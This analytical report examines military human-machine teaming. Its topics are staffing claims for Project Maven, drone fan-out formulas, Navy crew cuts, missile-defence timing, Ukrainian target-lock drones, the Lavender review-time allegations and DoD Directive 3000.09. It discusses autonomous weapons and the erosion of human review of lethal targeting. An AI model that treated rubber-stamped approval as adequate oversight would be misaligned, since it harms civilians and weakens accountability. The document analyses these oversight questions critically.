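The two numbers may not cover the same kinds of worker. The 20 were in the cell, while Kahn and colleagues describe the 2,000 as support staff from whom the earlier cell benefited. Maven has support staff too, including company engineers who are not among the 20. At least 21 companies, and perhaps as many as 70, worked on it. Palantir's engineers sat beside soldiers during exercises, taught them to use the system and went with them on deployments abroad. Another company tested the software continuously. When a change in the weather made an algorithm less accurate, the soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it.

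Kahn and colleagues also write, citing Probasco, that units using Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. But Probasco describes equal performance with a hundredth of the staff, so Kahn and colleagues seem to have reported a reduction in staff as a reduction in time.

A large saving probably remains after these corrections. Many of the engineers served more than one unit, so they shouldn't all be counted toward one cell. Even if 200 of them supported the 20 soldiers, the total would be about a ninth of 2,000. But the figure is good evidence only that Maven reduces the work of assembling information during an exercise, not that a wartime targeting staff can shrink by 99 percent.

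The United States has used Maven mainly to hit more targets. The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it now has about 80,000. It helped American forces strike over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before. Klare (2026), *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how Maven had performed in that war. Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would give each person in a cell of 20 only 72 seconds per decision.

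### How many machines can one person supervise?

Drones and ground robots promise a different kind of saving, in which one person looks after several machines. Researchers call the number that a person can handle the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used it as a measure of how much attention a robot demands. The usual formula is

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

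Neglect time is how long a machine can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up. If a drone can fly alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out, or number of drones one person can manage, is 90 ÷ 30 + 1 = 4. While one drone flies alone, the person can attend to the three others for 30 seconds each and return to the first just as it needs attention again.

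That schedule keeps the person busy every second. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Each drone in the example takes a quarter of the person's time, so three would take 75 percent, and by that standard the person should have only two.

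Real drones also don't take turns. If all four need attention at the same moment, one gets it immediately and the others wait 30, 60 and 90 seconds, an average of 45 seconds across the four. A waiting drone might circle harmlessly, or it might fly into range of an enemy missile. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add the waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

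With an average wait of 45 seconds, the result is 90 ÷ 75 + 1, or 2.2. This is a bad case, since the four drones won't always need attention at once, but an operator in combat has to be ready for it.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea on 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets. Each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences, with one of four levels of automation. Drones waited 35 seconds on average when they had to queue for the operator's attention, but 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed that anything was wrong. Including all the waiting reduced the predicted number of drones per person by 36 to 67 percent. The smallest drop was at the highest level of automation, where the software armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

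The help offered at the second-highest level made things worse. The software pointed out periods when the operator would be very busy and suggested changes to the schedule. Operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people were tested at each level, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the experiment shows how a tool meant to reduce work can also create it.

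Fan-out also depends on how much the operator trusts the machines. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long the person thinks it can, and found that the two most common models both overestimate how many robots a person can run. If the operator in the example is nervous and checks each drone after 45 seconds instead of 90, the fan-out falls from four to 2.5, even though the drones are no less capable.

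The mathematical analysis and simulations in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* suggest that the fan-out formula is not too generous. They gave a maximum team size that always equalled or exceeded the fan-out, and the order in which a person attended to the robots affected the result. Software that puts the most urgent machine first might therefore recover some of the capacity lost while robots wait for attention, but it would help less when a person fails to notice a problem.

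Longer neglect times permit much larger teams. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of pilots supervising inspection drones, used a version of the formula to estimate that one pilot could handle about ten drones, because each needed attention only about every 263 seconds. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, planned for teams of up to 250 air and ground robots. Its field trials showed that one person could supervise 100, but that person's workload repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold, according to *GURU* (2026).

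"One person" also understates the staffing in those trials. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes one team in the DARPA programme that had a commander to plan the mission, an operator, an engineer who looked after the swarm's health, a field logistics officer, and support staff who put the robots out and maintained them. The logistics post existed partly because of experimental conditions, including short battery life and safety rules, but an army in the field would also have to charge, carry and repair its robots.

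### The people behind a drone

An MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, normally has its own crew of a pilot and a sensor operator. In December 2023, a single crew in New Mexico controlled three Reapers at once, Givens reported for the Air Force in *Understanding AFSOC’s Adaptive Airborne Enterprise*. This cut the crew needed by two-thirds, but only for about 30 minutes, according to SOFX's *AFSOC Advances with Three MQ-9 Reapers Controlled by Single Crew*. The crew is also a small part of the labour, so the total saving was proportionally smaller.

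*Apples and Oranges*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the Air Force needed about 170 people to keep up one patrol with the MQ-1 or its successor, the Reaper, when both were flying, and about 260 with the larger Global Hawk. About 160 of those 260 analysed the images. Suppose that 20 of the 170 were pilots and sensor operators working in shifts. Three patrols would then take 510 people, and sharing one set of crews among the three patrols would save 40, or about 8 percent. Software that helps analysts could save far more labour than software that helps pilots, but analysts are also the people best placed to notice when a building's use has changed, for example to a school.

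Planners have often undercounted this work. In 2014, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Air Force had set staffing levels for drone units without counting all of their tasks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO*. A later audit, GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, found a shortage of instructors. The Air Force had also understated how many it needed because it was still using a 2009 training plan.

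Drones needed fewer people than crewed surveillance aircraft, both per aircraft and per hour of flying. But total staffing didn't fall, because commanders kept asking for more surveillance, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*. Maven's history so far looks similar. When a task takes less labour, commanders tend to want more of it. They may be right to, but then a government can't also count on a smaller payroll.

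The Ukrainian company Swarmer sells software that lets groups of drones coordinate themselves. Its founder, Serhii Kupriienko, told Defense One that the software cuts the people needed for a mission from nine to three: a planner, a navigator and a drone operator (*This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming*, 2025). He has a financial interest in the claim, but he also said that Ukrainian forces had used the software in more than 70,000 operations, far more experience than any American trial offers.

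Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) describes one night attack with three drones. The operator chose an area to search and told the drones to attack once they had found the target. One drone identified a Russian position and planned the route, and the others decided when to drop their bombs. The attack still took a crew of three, or one person per drone, and part of the labour saving came from letting the drones, rather than the crew, decide when to attack.

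### Uncrewed aircraft alongside fighters

The US Air Force plans to have at least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fighter pilots will direct in flight, by 2032. It has not settled how many each pilot will control. Its leaders at first suggested two to five. In January 2025 Major General Joseph Kunkel said tests and simulations supported larger numbers, and the head of Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, said one F-35 could already control eight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*. Kunkel thought fairly simple autonomy had reduced pilots' workload enough to make larger numbers practical.

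Luke Cropsey, now a lieutenant general in the service's acquisition office, was less confident in December 2026. He said the mental load on operators was already "literally overwhelming" (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). He wants the aircraft to give pilots simple decisions, however complicated the underlying data.

The fan-out formula suggests why eight would be hard. It assumes that the person has nothing else to do, but a fighter pilot is also flying and fighting. If the pilot can spare a third of their time, and each drone needs 30 seconds of attention at a time, the pilot can manage eight only if each needs attention no more than once every 12 minutes. That may be realistic on the way to a target, but it seems much less likely during an air battle, when the pilot has the least time to spare.

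The Air Force expects large labour savings on the ground. A spokesperson said that the first unit, at Beale Air Force Base in California, would need "an order of magnitude" fewer people than traditional fighter or drone units, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New CCA Unit at Beale Won’t Be ‘Schoolhouse’ to Teach Pilots*. The main reason, which has little to do with teamwork, is that human pilots have to fly regularly to stay in practice and software doesn't, so the aircraft can stay in a hangar. General Wilsbach told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the aircraft would probably fly about once a month and would need much less maintenance as a result.

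This is a sensible way to save money in peacetime, but in a long war the aircraft would fly often, and the Air Force would need people to refuel, arm and repair them. An exercise in April 2026 gave some early evidence of how many. Airmen flew one of the new jets, Anduril's YFQ-44A, for several days from a simulated forward base. Anduril said this took "a handful" of maintainers with a few days' training, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. However, an official photograph from the exercise shows the company's own technicians working on the aircraft with the airmen. Several days with a new prototype and its makers nearby are not enough to establish how many people a squadron would need after months of combat.

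None of these plans removes the fighter pilot. If they succeed, the Air Force will have more aircraft for each person, but it won't necessarily employ fewer people.

### What happened when the Navy cut its crews

The US Navy has tested at full scale whether technology lets fewer people do the same work. Between 2003 and 2012, under its "optimal manning" policy, it reduced the crews of its surface ships. It expected to lower its personnel costs and to make up for the missing sailors with new equipment and more efficient ways of working. It also designed new ships for very small crews. The littoral combat ship was to have a core crew of 40, compared with about 200 on the frigates it would replace.

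The savings were disappointing. The GAO reported in May 2017 that smaller crews had cut personnel costs on most types of ship, but that higher maintenance costs offset those savings and the backlog of postponed repairs grew. Navy officials attributed the higher maintenance costs partly to the smaller crews and partly to longer deployments and other factors. In 2014 the GAO had found that sailors on the littoral combat ship USS Freedom slept about six hours a day, two fewer than the Navy standard, even though contractors did much of the maintenance. The Navy later moved to crews of about 70.

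The Navy had also underestimated the workload. Its staffing model allowed for 81 hours on duty a week, but a Navy study in 2014 found that sailors were on duty for 108. The model also left out crews' work in port. If a ship has enough people only when each works a third longer than planned, the Navy has shifted labour to the remaining sailors rather than saved it.

In 2017 two destroyers collided with merchant ships in the western Pacific. Seven sailors died on the USS Fitzgerald in June and ten on the USS John S. McCain in August. In September the GAO told Congress that the Navy had earlier cut crews without proper analysis, and that the cuts might be creating safety risks. It also found that 37 percent of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired, including some for seamanship.

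The McCain's controls contributed directly to its collision with a tanker. The crew controlled steering and engine power through touchscreens, and a sailor at one station could take over functions from another station. The helmsman had trouble controlling both speed and course in a busy shipping lane, so the captain ordered a second sailor to take over the speed. The crew accidentally transferred the steering as well, and the helmsman thought it had failed. The second sailor then slowed one propeller but not the other, which helped turn the ship into the tanker's path. Some of the sailors on watch had come from a ship with different controls and had little training on the McCain's.

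The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the McCain collision mainly on poor Navy oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. It also found that the design of the touchscreens made mistakes more likely. For the Fitzgerald collision, it blamed the bridge team's failure to act early to avoid the other ship, and listed the Navy's poor management of schedules, training and fatigue as contributing causes. The Navy later decided to put physical throttles back on its destroyers.

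The McCain had enough people on its bridge, but they were tired and didn't understand the controls, so the collisions don't prove that small crews cause accidents. The link to crewing is less direct. When a ship is short of people, its crew has less time for training and sleep, and it borrows sailors from elsewhere. Planners can easily miss these effects if they count only the posts removed.

### Saving the clerks or saving the reviewers

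Proponents promise that human-machine teams will make fewer mistakes and need fewer people. Both can be true if software takes over clerical work and the same number of people still check the results. The two promises conflict when an armed force cuts the people who do the checking, as the Pentagon did with its civilian-protection staff before the Minab strike.

Cukor's estimate roughly illustrates how the conflict could arise with Maven. If 2,000 people spent 3 percent of their time on analysis, they did as much of it as 60 people would full-time. A cell of 20 that never had to gather data would have only a third as much time for analysis. This calculation is loose, because many of the 2,000 were presumably never analysts and software now does some of the analysis. But it shows that a force could free its staff from nearly all the drudgery and still give each decision less thought than before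 if it cut too many people.

Cutting reviewers lets more errors through, even if each reviewer misses many. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and each reviewer independently catches 40 percent of the errors they see. One reviewer lets 30 errors through, and two in succession let 18 through. Removing the second reviewer halves the checking work but lets through two-thirds more errors. The second reviewer provides this protection only by checking a separate source of information, not by rereading the same database entry.

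Budget officers will be tempted to cut reviewers, especially when the software is good. A reviewer of accurate software agrees with it nearly every time, so the post looks like a waste of money until the software, or the data behind it, is wrong. Cutting maintainers has a more visible effect, because broken aircraft go unrepaired.

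## What does waiting for a human decision cost?

Waiting for a person to decide puts a military at the greatest disadvantage when a missile is seconds away or a drone has lost its radio link, and at very little disadvantage when the target is a building. Navies cope with missiles by setting rules beforehand and letting the machine fire within them. Ukrainian drone crews choose a target and let software fly the last stretch. In planned bombing, commanders create much of the time pressure themselves when they decide how many targets to hit in a day and how many people will check them.

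### Missiles that arrive in 90 seconds

A ship's radar might detect an anti-ship missile flying just above the waves at 27 kilometres, because the curve of the Earth hides it until then. At 300 metres a second, slightly slower than sound, the missile would arrive in 90 seconds. If an officer took 30 seconds to decide whether to fire, a third of that time would be gone and the missile would be 9 kilometres closer.

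The delay leaves the ship fewer chances to shoot. Suppose its interceptors fly at 900 metres a second, the crew needs five seconds after each shot to see whether it hit, and an interceptor can't hit anything closer than 5 kilometres. The ship has time for four shots if it fires at once, but only three if it waits 30 seconds. If each shot has a 70 percent chance of hitting, the chance that the missile gets through more than triples, from 0.8 percent (0.3 to the fourth power) to 2.7 percent, though the ship will probably survive either way.

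Waiting for the officer's decision is much more dangerous when missiles are faster or arrive together. A missile three times as fast arrives in 30 seconds, just as the officer decides. If four of the slower missiles arrive together and the officer approves each engagement in turn, only the first two approvals come in time. The officer could approve all four at once, but would then be deciding about a kind of threat rather than about each missile.

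Automatic defences take this a step further because people decide in advance which kinds of threat to fire at. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that many warships carry as a last defence, searches for fast incoming objects, works out from their course and speed whether they threaten the ship, and fires without approval for each one. Sailors decide when to put it in automatic mode and can make it hold fire. On Aegis ships, the crew can enter rules in advance about which speeds, heights and directions of approach count as a threat. Once they activate those rules, the computer can fire at anything that meets them while the crew watches. The US counter-rocket gun is a land-based Phalanx, but its operators must authorise each engagement, so the same gun can be used with a person in the loop, who approves each engagement, or on the loop, who supervises and can stop it.

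*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) says automated air defences complete engagements by themselves, but only within narrow limits that people set in advance. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, at the US National Defense University, argues more generally that as autonomy grows, human authority matters more in design, programming and authorisation than at the moment of action. Critics of automatic fire tend to overlook that a crew can spend hours on its rules, far longer than anyone can think about a missile already in flight. But the crew can't foresee everything that will fit the rules, and the computer will fire on a stray airliner that fits them just as it would on a missile.

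Automatic fire is easiest to justify at sea, where hardly anything harmless flies towards a warship at 300 metres a second just above the water. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns against treating air defence as a precedent. It argues that newer AI systems are trained rather than programmed, so nobody can reliably predict how they will behave in conditions unlike their training. Yet there are proposals to use them for targeting on the ground and in cities. The warning seems right, because the Phalanx naval gun depends on few harmless objects resembling its targets, and a city street does not meet that condition.

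### Drones that lose their operator

A person who has to approve or guide an attack must stay connected to the weapon, and an enemy can jam the connection. Many Ukrainian drones therefore have a function called target lock. The Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal (2026) described it in August, citing Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment. The operator marks an object in the drone's video, and software on board then tracks the object and corrects the flight path until impact, even if the video or command link drops out. Even without jamming, the Hornet, a strike drone that communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, can lose its signal when it turns sharply or dives.

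Zhluktenko said that these drones are not yet fully autonomous weapons, because the operator still makes the final choice of target. Summers similarly notes that a fire-and-forget missile carries out a human decision rather than making one. But the operator loses the chance to change their mind. If a drone flies at 30 metres a second and its link fails 900 metres from the target, the operator can't call off the attack during the last 30 seconds, even if a bus pulls up. Artillery crews have always accepted this limit, because they can't recall a shell after firing it.

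According to Zhluktenko, a significant share of modern Ukrainian drones have target lock. Recent accounts don't give an exact share, or current hit rates with and without it. The benefit must depend heavily on how often links fail. Suppose operators have marked targets for 100 drones, and drones whose links hold hit their targets 80 percent of the time. Drones whose links fail hit 70 percent of the time with target lock and never without it. If 40 links fail, target lock raises the number of hits from 48 to 76. If only five fail, it raises the number from 76 to about 80. So a hit rate from a heavily jammed part of the front would be a poor guide to how much target lock helps elsewhere.

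Ukrainian forces also keep operators connected by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which leaves no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these now make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. This is strong evidence that jamming doesn't by itself force an army to hand control to software, although a drone can fly no further than its cable. For longer flights, crews can use satellites. Farrell (2026), in *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways*, describes the Zozulia, a heavy attack drone that pilots can fly over satellite internet from a control room anywhere in Ukraine. But satellite links fail too. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reports that disruptions to Starlink in October threatened Ukraine's recent progress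 in shooting down jet-powered drones.

A drone that doesn't need a signal may get through electronic jamming that stops others. The adviser Serhii Beskrestnov told UNITED24 Media that two zones of jamming over Kyiv block the Shahed attack drones that depend on GPS or radio, but that autonomous ones still hit the city (*Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*).

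On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Ukraine recorded these as the first civilian deaths from such a weapon, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that the drone used a small Nvidia computer that isn't sold in Russia but is available from resellers. "Fully autonomous" may overstate the drone's independence, because The Insider reports that operators had directed it towards a particular place. The software still did the targeting, which is a bigger role than following an object that a person has marked.

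Defending against drones combines both problems, since the targets are fast and the links unreliable. Ukraine's defence ministry says it has technology that automates up to 95 percent of the process of intercepting an enemy drone, 24 Kanal reports. The operator only picks the target. The percentage measures steps in the process, and the remaining 5 percent includes choosing the target, which is the most important decision if the object is a friendly aircraft.

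### Mass, endurance and safer crews

Autonomy has benefits even when nobody is jamming the link and there is plenty of time. Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics told 24 Kanal's source that autonomous functions let one operator control more drones at once, which matters to a country with fewer soldiers than its enemy. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment said in *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that each operator in Ukraine currently controls about five drones, and potentially up to ten. He also said he knew of no truly intelligent swarm.

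Software also lets a drone continue its mission when a pilot could no longer guide it. Some Ukrainian drones compare what their cameras see with satellite maps, so they can follow a route when GPS is jammed. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones close to Russian air bases in lorries. Some lost their signal but continued along programmed routes and hit the targets planners had assigned them.

Crews are safer the further they are from the fighting, but most of that benefit comes from remote control. One member of the Zozulia's crew spent years flying smaller drones much closer to the front. He now works further back and still makes the decision to attack, though a team has to go out to launch the aircraft. Autonomy adds to his safety only where a control link cannot reach.

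An army can also attack in large numbers without AI. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, told the same Council on Foreign Relations audience that Iran had used thousands of cheap drones very effectively and that, as far as anyone could tell, they had no AI. They flew to coordinates people had chosen in advance. Such drones work well against fixed targets such as refineries and data centres, but to hit moving vehicles in large numbers, an army needs either many pilots or software that can follow a target.

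### How long does each target get?

Most of the targets in a bombing campaign are not about to hit anyone. The time for checking them depends on a simple division:

minutes per target = reviewers × hours worked × 60 ÷ number of targets

American forces struck over 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran and about 13,000 in 38 days, or an average of 342 a day. The table shows how much time each target would get if every reviewer worked 12 hours without a break and each target had only one reviewer.

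| Reviewers | Time per target at 1,000 a day | Time per target at 342 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 7 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 20 | 14 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 50 | 36 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 100 | 1 hour 12 minutes | 3 hours 30 minutes |

With 50 reviewers, even the first day's pace leaves time to look at a recent picture of each target. The bottleneck is the commander's approval. Shanahan said that a three-star commander usually decides whether to hit a nominated target, and one commander who had to approve 1,000 of them in a 12-hour day would have 43 seconds for each. In practice commanders can delegate, approve targets in groups or do the work weeks before the first strike. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long anyone spent on the targets from the number of strikes in a day unless they also know how many people reviewed them and when they started.

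The effect of a review delay depends on how long the target stays in place. If mobile missile launchers stay in one place for 20 minutes on average and leave at random times, a five-minute review would lose about 22 percent of the chances to hit them. The same review would lose practically no chances to hit a factory. Shanahan said the approval process for "dynamic" targets, those that appear during the fighting, could take less than ten minutes.

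The White House's breakdown of the strikes on Iran, which Klare reports, includes 1,500 air-defence targets, more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,450 industrial ones. Hitting air defences quickly and all at once makes sense because any that survive can shoot at the next wave of aircraft, and some can move. The factories, about one in nine of the targets, can't move. According to Klare, officials also indicated that they valued speed later in the war because it let American forces keep striking before Iran could rebuild. That is a reason to strike again within days or weeks, but it doesn't explain why checking a fixed site, such as the school in Minab, can't take an extra hour.

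Speed has become a measure of success. Fortune (2026) reports that in the Second World War and Vietnam, up to six months could pass between gathering intelligence and bombing the target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign against Iran, said that AI tools had cut processes from hours or days to seconds, according to Chatham House, a London think tank. Planning in the Air Force's DASH trials also reportedly took seconds. The time saved could give reviewers longer to check each target, but if commanders use it to add targets, each one gets no more attention than before.

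Shanahan, who has spent years promoting military AI, said he was most concerned about time. He warned that pressure on a command to find more and more targets could lead to rubber-stamping. Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official on the same panel, said fast targeting makes it harder to be certain who the target is and how many bystanders the strike will harm. Both know the process from inside, but their comments are warnings rather than findings about the Iran campaign.

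### Lavender, Gospel and the 20-second review

The best-known allegation of rubber-stamping concerns Israel's war in Gaza. Feldstein described two Israeli systems. Lavender nominated people it linked to Hamas or a related armed group, and Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) nominated buildings. He recalled that Israel collected roughly a million phone calls a day, far more than analysts could listen to, which helps explain why the army wanted software. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper from a European policy institute, cites investigative reports that Gospel recommended more bombing sites than human analysts ever could, including the homes of junior operatives.

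Much of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine, which The Foreign Service Journal (2026) cites as proof that the dangers of AI targeting are no longer hypothetical. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm the target was a man. If that is accurate, the check could catch a woman the software had marked by mistake, but it was nearly useless against the most likely kind of error, a man wrongly marked because of his phone or name.

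The Israeli military disputed this account. It said it didn't use AI to identify terrorists, and that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources rather than a list of people whom forces could attack. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the legal definition and Israel's own rules.

The two accounts disagree more about how people used the technology than about the technology itself. The army can call a program that cross-references sources and ranks names "a database", while an officer under pressure to produce targets can treat it as a target generator. An army can also require an independent examination that its officers skip. We can't establish whether they followed the rule from its text or from the testimony of a few anonymous officers, who may have described the worst weeks or units. Records of how long each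 file stayed open before approval would be better evidence, but Israel has not published any.

Later discussion has not resolved the dispute. In mid-2026, Feldstein said that review times had been "pretty quick", but he was still relying on reports by +972, The Guardian and others. He had heard only anecdotally that Israel was using similar systems against Iran. Shanahan had no doubt that it was, though he inferred this from what armies do with the tools they have.

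People who accept the 20-second figure can still disagree about whether that is long enough. The Lemkin Institute, an organisation that campaigns against genocide, argues that a 20-second assessment can't meet the legal requirement for meaningful control, which includes considering how circumstances might change. But the time spent on final approval matters most when nobody has done the earlier work, and 20 seconds might be enough if analysts had already spent an hour studying that person.

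An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes how software affects people's responses to recommendations from how it affects the number of lawful targets an army can find and attack. An army that finds ten times as many lawful targets may do far more damage, even if it identifies every one correctly. Longer reviews wouldn't solve this problem, because a careful reviewer looking at one target at a time would approve them all.

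### Would waiting for approval lose a war?

Amir Husain, co-author of a book on AI and war, told Fortune that the US military is using AI to compress its "OODA loop", the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In theory, the faster side changes the situation before the slower side has finished responding to the last change. Cooper said the aim was to make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

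Better software strengthens this argument. Suppose the machine's part of an engagement takes 60 seconds and a person takes another 30 to approve the result, which is a third of the total. If the machine's part falls to five seconds, approval takes up 86 percent of the total, and an enemy who skips approval can act seven times in the same 35 seconds. A country can't prevent this by forgoing autonomy, because an opponent may not do the same, and the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia ran on a computer that anyone can buy second-hand. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants tighter limits but accepts that there is a serious case for autonomy and that AI can process information faster than any human team can.

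This argument is convincing for missile defence and for fights between drones, where the slower side may be destroyed before it can shoot. It is weaker for whole wars, which do not depend only on targeting. The United States found and struck targets in Iran faster than in any earlier campaign, and Shanahan said that it destroyed Iran's conventional forces at the outset. But Iran had largely given up on fighting with those forces. It instead used cheap drones and missiles against oil and gas plants, American radars and tanker aircraft, and an Amazon data centre. More than three months after the first strikes, the panel's moderator described the situation as something like a ceasefire under continual test.

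Speed can also be worth less than it seems because a lawful strike may still be a mistake. Summers explains that in British practice a legal adviser considers whether forces could strike a target lawfully, while a policy adviser considers whether they should. A strike that kills the right commander may split a coalition or turn a community against the troops who depend on it for intelligence. No fixed rule settles such questions, so software can't simply answer them faster. Summers thinks Western forces can't preserve their present procedures at machine speed, and he wants governments to agree now on which judgments must stay human.

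In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but he opposes them in close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. In 2009 he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan and authorised his men to fire after radio intercepts, his snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

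Ramos's story is an odd defence of human judgment, since human judgment failed. He says that software might have changed the outcome by pointing out contradictions between the reports. The incident is better evidence for giving a platoon leader a machine that checks his judgment than for thinking he would outperform it. It also shows that a person with time, training and several sources of information can still be wrong.

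### The hearing and the new command

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that involve AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The five witnesses included Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*). None represented the Pentagon or a defence company, so nobody was there to present the military's case for speed.

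Critics have specific grounds for objecting to hasty approvals. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks in June, identifies three judgments within an approval, namely which target to hit, what kind of force to apply and how heavily to count the likely civilian harm. A commander with 43 seconds per target would have about 14 seconds for each judgment. The record also looks the same whether or not the person thought hard. In a scenario from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an officer authorises a strike and the system logs her approval, although she was in the loop "in name only". An article in Small Wars Journal, *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), similarly argues that control involves more than who makes the final click.

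Critics of very quick approvals have not said how much time would be enough. Feldstein asked a Council on Foreign Relations audience whether it was 70 seconds or a couple of minutes, but did not answer. There may be no general answer, because a minute is plenty for a tank in an empty desert but far too little for a house in a city. If a very quick approval adds nothing, an army could slow down, as the critics want, but it could also drop the approval to save time.

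Good Morning America (2026) reports that the Pentagon says it will keep people in charge of lethal decisions, and that President Trump told Time magazine in April that he "wouldn't allow AI to do it". But the Pentagon is investing in machines that need less supervision. On 30 September, two weeks after the hearing, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Peniston (2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command, which would give it the same status as the headquarters that ran the war with Iran.

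Under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027, and the command is to be ready for its first operations by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if legislation doesn't come.

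The command is good evidence that the United States wants many more uncrewed weapons soon, but weaker evidence that it plans to stop requiring human approval. Its approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly and to win "the cost exchange", meaning that its weapons should cost less than what they destroy or what an enemy spends to stop them. A force could pursue that goal with remotely piloted drones. But as drones become cheaper and more numerous, giving each one a pilot and a secure link becomes more expensive, and the temptation to let them complete attacks without human control grows.

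## What do military rules require of the human?

No general American rule requires a person to approve each shot a weapon fires, although the doctrine for a particular weapon may. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can exercise that judgment before launch. The policy doesn't cover software that only recommends targets. President Trump ordered a rewrite of the policy in June 2026, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December. British policy is similarly flexible. The text that 128 states agreed at UN talks in September is not binding.

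### What Directive 3000.09 asks for

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive binds the whole department, including the combatant commands, so it would also bind the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it does not cover the CIA, which has played an active part in using armed drones.

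The directive uses the usual "select and engage" definition of an autonomous weapon, which includes weapons that a supervisor can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but "any tank of this model" is not.

By these definitions, a Ukrainian drone with target lock is semi-autonomous even after it loses its link, because an operator chose its target. The same drone would be autonomous if the operator told it to search a valley and attack any tank it found.

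The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" for both kinds of weapon but doesn't define the phrase. The requirement applies to the weapon's design, and "appropriate" lets the level vary. In a 2018 working paper for the UN talks, the US government explained that no single level of judgment suits every situation and that computers may perform some functions better than people.

A commander could choose a stretch of sea, a two-hour period and a type of enemy warship, then launch a weapon that finds and attacks such ships by itself. This could satisfy the directive if the commander understood how the weapon would behave there, even though nobody would see the individual ships before the weapon hit them. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator.

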